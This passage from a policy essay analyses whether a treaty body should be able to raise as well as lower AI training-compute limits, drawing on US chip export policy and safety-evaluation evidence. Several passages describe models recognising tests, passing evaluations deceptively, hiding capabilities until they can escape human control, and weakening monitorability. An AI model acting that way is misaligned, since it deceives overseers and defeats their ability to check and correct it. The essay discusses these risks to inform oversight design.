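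The H20 met the export limits when Nvidia designed it, but the Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and orders it could no longer use. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration assured Nvidia in July that it could resume shipments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and also argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chips.

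In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 line. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026. Three people with knowledge of the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls, had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

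Lobbying alone does not explain the reversals. The revenue shares suggest a commercial motive and the magnets a diplomatic one, while the argument about dependence on American technology is partly a security argument for selling. Officials gave several of these reasons at once, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. Sales did not have to pass any published test of safety or risk, so the episode is a better guide to a two-way body without a stated standard than to one that can raise a limit only on strong evidence.

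The direction may now be changing again. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that the House Speaker spoke of a growing consensus for limits after a scandal over Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill. A similar measure was dropped from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. But on 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the new provisions, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

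*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a bill that would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The licensing procedure would be asymmetric, because officials could refuse a licence on their own but Congress could stop them from granting one. The default would still favour the sale, since a licence would go through if Congress did nothing.

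The episode gives some support to the worry that, under a treaty, a small yearly chance of a wrongful raise adds up. The administration that imposed the H20 ban loosened the rules twice within a year of it. But Congress may also tighten them within a year of the second loosening, so discretion has not moved the rules in only one direction. It clearly made planning difficult, and companies responded by designing for the current rules and lobbying over the next ones.

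### A reporting rule that lasted fifteen months

The United States also had a rule based directly on training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The Commerce Department could raise or lower both thresholds.

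The Commerce Department never needed to use its power to adjust the reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, and later that week ordered a review of policies that might hold back American AI. The department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from developers but had not finalized it. The power to adjust the threshold did not protect the reporting duty itself, which the president could end by revoking the order.

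The repeal ended a disclosure requirement rather than a limit on training, so it shows little about how developers would react to a higher cap. It does show that a disclosure requirement can be repealed while it is still needed. The threshold would have needed revision anyway, because some frontier models now fall below it. California adopted the same threshold in a state law on frontier models in September 2025.

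### Leaders, followers and their companies

States will judge a revision partly by how it affects their rivals. Suppose one country has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and another has enough for 10^25. Under a cap of 10^24, they can train equally large models. Raising the cap to 10^25 lets both use ten times as much compute, but raising it further to 10^26 helps only the leader. The follower will therefore prefer a cap of about 10^25 and oppose anything higher until it has more chips.

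A lead in algorithms has the opposite effect. If the leader has the threefold method and the follower does not, cutting the cap to a third leaves the leader's models as capable as they were before, while the follower's fall far below that level. The leader may then propose cuts in the name of safety, and the follower may resist them, whatever either thinks about the danger. A treaty body would have to specify whose efficiency gains each cut was meant to offset.

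Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement, but that lead may be short. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A country with a six-month lead has less reason to leave the treaty over a strict limit than one that believes it is several years ahead.

Companies do not always want what their governments want. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, while many in Congress wanted to keep them out. Beijing also held back chips that Washington had already licensed. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small number of H200s had reached China. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs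 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

Beijing was also building up its own chip industry, which cheap access to Nvidia's products could have weakened. At the same time, it objected to the American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). These positions are consistent if Beijing wants to decide for itself how far to depend on foreign chips. In a treaty council, a government like this might vote against a higher limit that its own developers wanted, or against a cut that they could easily have accepted.

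Dependence on foreign chips also affects which countries stay in the treaty. A country that imports its chips risks losing them if it leaves, so it may accept a strict limit. As its own factories improve, it has less to lose by leaving and may no longer tolerate the limit it accepted when it signed. If the treaty body could raise limits as well as lower them, the country could ask for a higher one before leaving, as Japan asked the whaling commission for decades. If the other members intended to refuse every request, the country would at least have known under a lower-only rule, when it signed, that the limit would not rise.

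## What evidence would justify raising a limit

A treaty body that can raise compute limits needs a way to tell whether larger training runs have become safe. Several proposals offer a test but do not specify how much evidence would be enough.

### The tests in published proposals

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for ending the halt in the MIRI draft. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years. Experts would have to agree that the resulting methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. The world would also need a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power or geopolitical instability.

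A long research record might not justify raising the limit, because during the halt researchers could study only existing models and new ones below the limit. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, where humanity might not recover from a failure. Researchers could therefore solve every problem they found without encountering the most dangerous one. A theory that correctly predicted how new models would behave would be stronger evidence than a long list of solved problems.

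Expert consensus is easier to measure, but researchers from leading AI conferences were far from it in a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite. When asked what would happen if AI came to outperform humans at every task, 38% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Pollsters can measure public support, but governments would have to decide which countries' publics count and how large a majority is enough.

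Miotti and Wasil's "compelling evidence" test is the loosest, because the international agency that could lift the moratorium would also decide what evidence is compelling.

Aguirre's test is the strictest, requiring something like provable safety guarantees. The *Appendixes* would accept less for models below the cap. A model that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. The model would also need an off switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre's rules on legal liability also accept a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm as an alternative to proof.

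| Condition | What a technical body could check | What remains a political judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Record of solving alignment problems (MIRI) | Whether the solutions work on models that exist | Whether the problems were hard enough to matter |
| Agreement on methods (MIRI, Statement on Superintelligence) | What experts believe | Who counts as an expert, and how much dissent to allow |
| Controls on misuse and proliferation (MIRI) | Whether the controls withstand attack | How much leakage is tolerable |
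| Globally monitored project (MIRI) | Whether it follows its own rules | Who runs it, and what "due caution" means |
| Provable guarantees (Aguirre) | Whether the proof is valid | Whether it covers the harms that matter |
| Compelling evidence (Miotti and Wasil) | The test results | Whether they are compelling |
| Public support (Statement on Superintelligence) | Poll results | Whose support is needed |

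Most of these tests are meant for ending a ban on superintelligence and would be excessive for raising a limit from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. None of the proposals sets a separate test for an increase that small. Aguirre's safety case for models below the cap would be a reasonable place to start, although the states would still have to decide how much risk to authorise.

Leaders might also raise a limit without any new evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments may fear that a secret project will build superintelligence despite the treaty. Those governments would then have to weigh that risk against the risk of ending the treaty and building it themselves. That decision would depend more on intelligence reports than on alignment research, so a technical body could not make it for them.

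### Safety evidence in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (2026), which tests advanced models for the British government, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. It said that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An agency applying Miotti and Wasil's test that month would have had little basis for calling the evidence compelling.

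Models are also becoming harder to oversee. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the institute's tests that many of the properties that help overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

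Outsiders often cannot examine the existing evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

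A treaty body would have the same reason to keep such information secret, since publishing it could loosen the limit in practice. But a government asked to vote for a higher limit would then have to trust conclusions it could not check, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. To address this, the body could let inspectors from rival states see everything in confidence and report separately. That would also make it harder for a developer to select favourable evidence.

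Developers have begun to offer some of this access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk teams have. The oversight measure is the most relevant to raising a limit, because it could show whether oversight was keeping up as models improved.

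### Why a proof about software does not cover a trained model

Aguirre's standard may seem closer to being met now that AI can write proofs. Formal verification, or proving mathematically that software has a given property, used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

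A proof of this kind starts with an exact statement of what the program must or must not do, such as "the program must never write outside the memory it has been given." The prover then follows the program's instructions and shows that the statement holds for every permitted input, while testing could cover only some.

The code that runs an AI model is also a program, and a proof could establish that it multiplies and adds the model's numbers correctly. But the same code would run a harmless model or a dangerous one, because the difference lies in the numbers that training produced. Nobody wrote those numbers for a purpose that a prover could follow, and Scher and colleagues describe how the numbers produce behaviour as effectively opaque.

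Even if a prover could reason about all those numbers, someone would still have to define safe behaviour mathematically. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model of the software and its own specification. They work for a company that verifies software, and they argue that the main difficulty has moved from constructing proofs to choosing what to prove.

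Suppose a developer adds a filter that deletes any answer naming a banned chemical. A proof could guarantee that the name never gets through, but the model could still describe how to make the chemical without naming it. The statement "the model never helps anyone make a chemical weapon" would cover this case, but nobody knows how to express it in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, because whether an answer helps depends on who reads it and what they already know.

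Researchers can prove some narrow properties of small networks, such as that slight changes to a particular image will not change the label a network gives it. Better AI provers may extend such proofs to larger networks. These provers would help a treaty body only if people could also agree on a statement of safety worth proving.

Program proofs are already useful for the systems around a model. They could strengthen the software that stops thieves from copying a model, or the software on chips that reports training compute to inspectors. The 123 proofs are therefore better evidence of progress towards MIRI's condition on misuse and proliferation controls than towards its condition on alignment.

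### Why a cut needs less evidence than an increase

Suppose testers find that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can help an amateur make a biological weapon. This proves that a limit of 10^24 FLOP is too high to prevent that ability. If testers don't find the ability, 5 × 10^23 FLOP might still be enough, because another developer could bring it out with better prompts, further training or a better algorithm. The test is even weaker evidence about what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do, since that model does not exist yet.

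A model can pass many tests and still fail in rare situations. If it fails in one situation out of 10,000, it has a 5% chance of passing about 30,000 independent tests in a row. Testers would therefore need that many passes to be reasonably confident that the failure rate was below 0.01%. Even then, the result would apply only if the tests resembled real use, which becomes doubtful once a model can tell tests from real use.

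If a test misses some dangerous models, passing it can lower a model's estimated risk only so far. Suppose that one in ten proposed models is dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. If a model fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 10% to 90%. If it passes, the chance falls to 2.2%. Repeating the test would not lower that figure if the dangerous models passed by recognising the test, because they would pass again.

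In the earlier example of 100 exemptions, the states could accept a risk of at most 0.01% for each run. Passing a single test would lower the risk from 10% to 0.01% only if the test missed no more than about one dangerous model in 1,100. Cutting a limit would require much weaker evidence. A 2% chance of danger was enough in the earlier example where a justified cut was worth 100 and a mistaken one lasted two years.

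A treaty body has good reason to demand more evidence for an increase than for a cut, but not every cut is easy to justify. A demonstrated danger shows that the limit is too high, but not how far it should fall. Some dangers may also have little to do with training compute. If criminals can already use an existing model for cyberattacks, lowering the limit on new training runs will not end their access to it.

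### Learning from small increases

Supporters of gradual increases reasonably reply that nobody will have evidence about larger models if nobody may train them. A treaty body could allow slightly larger training runs under close monitoring, predict what the models will be able to do, and stop if the predictions prove wrong. The planned increases in Plan A rely on a similar process.

Kaplan describes a version that companies could adopt without a treaty. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. A treaty that relied on pretraining loss alone could also miss dangerous gains from reinforcement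 learning.

Raising a limit in smaller steps takes longer. Raising it from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP takes four steps if the limit doubles each time and eleven if it rises by 25%. With six months of testing at each step, the process takes two years in the first case and five and a half in the second.

Better algorithms can turn a small increase in the limit into a large increase in effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, raising the limit by 25% every six months lets effective compute grow about 2.2-fold over each six-month period, or threefold if efficiency grows sixfold each year. To hold the increase in effective compute to 25% when efficiency triples each year, the body would have to lower the limit by 28% every six months. A body that may only lower limits could therefore run the same experiment while algorithms were improving, by cutting the limit a little less than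 needed to offset the efficiency gain.

The main objection is that danger may appear suddenly even when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a model can carry out a cyberattack only by getting 50 steps right in a row, with the same chance of success at each step.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

Testers who measured only complete attacks would see almost no successes at first and then a rapid rise, which they could have anticipated by measuring each step. Raising the limit in small increments therefore works reasonably well for skills that testers know how to break into parts.

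A record of good behaviour is weaker evidence for raising a limit if a model hides what it can do. The record would be misleading if a model with aims of its own behaved well at every step until it was capable enough to escape human control. Scher and colleagues also warn that another algorithmic advance as large as the transformer could come with little notice.

If the limit rises in steps of 25%, the first dangerous run would use at most 25% more effective compute than the minimum dangerous amount. The argument for gradual increases depends on that first model being only slightly dangerous, so that overseers catch its first attempt to do harm and learn from it. People who expect the first serious failure to be irreversible will think that small steps only delay it. Taylor and colleagues' results favour caution, because overseers are getting worse at noticing danger, and a model that is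 slightly too dangerous does less harm only if they notice it.

Exempting a single training run in a secured data centre would be less risky than raising the limit for everyone, because inspectors would have only one model to guard. But even if that model proved safe, that would not show that other developers could train safely at the same scale with different methods and weaker precautions.

### What 166 experts agreed on

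*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about setting and checking thresholds. The researchers invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
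| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem | 1.23 |
| Weaknesses in model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 1.21 |
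| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Schuett and colleagues interpret "future-proof" to mean that thresholds should be updated frequently, though they admit the term is ambiguous. The score therefore suggests support for revising limits, but the survey had no question about whether a body should be able to raise them as well as lower them. The survey also mostly concerned thresholds that trigger extra checks or precautions, so the experts might have answered differently about a ban.

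The experts' doubts about measuring risk apply directly to raising a limit. On average, they neither supported nor opposed (0.00) automatically blocking a model's release when it exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because methods of estimating risk are unreliable. A treaty that automatically raised its limit when estimated risk fell below a set figure would depend on the same methods, and a mistake could be much harder to reverse.

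The experts also gave the public a smaller role than the Statement on Superintelligence does. They rated public input into setting thresholds at 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions. Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute usefully. That concern is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but less so for deciding how much risk to accept.

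Participants from companies were less worried about weaknesses in model evaluations, rating the problem 0.67, compared with 1.46 among everyone else. They may know the tests better or have more to gain from trusting them. Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A panel deciding whether to raise a limit could guard against possible bias by letting company experts present evidence but leaving the vote to members with no stake in the result.
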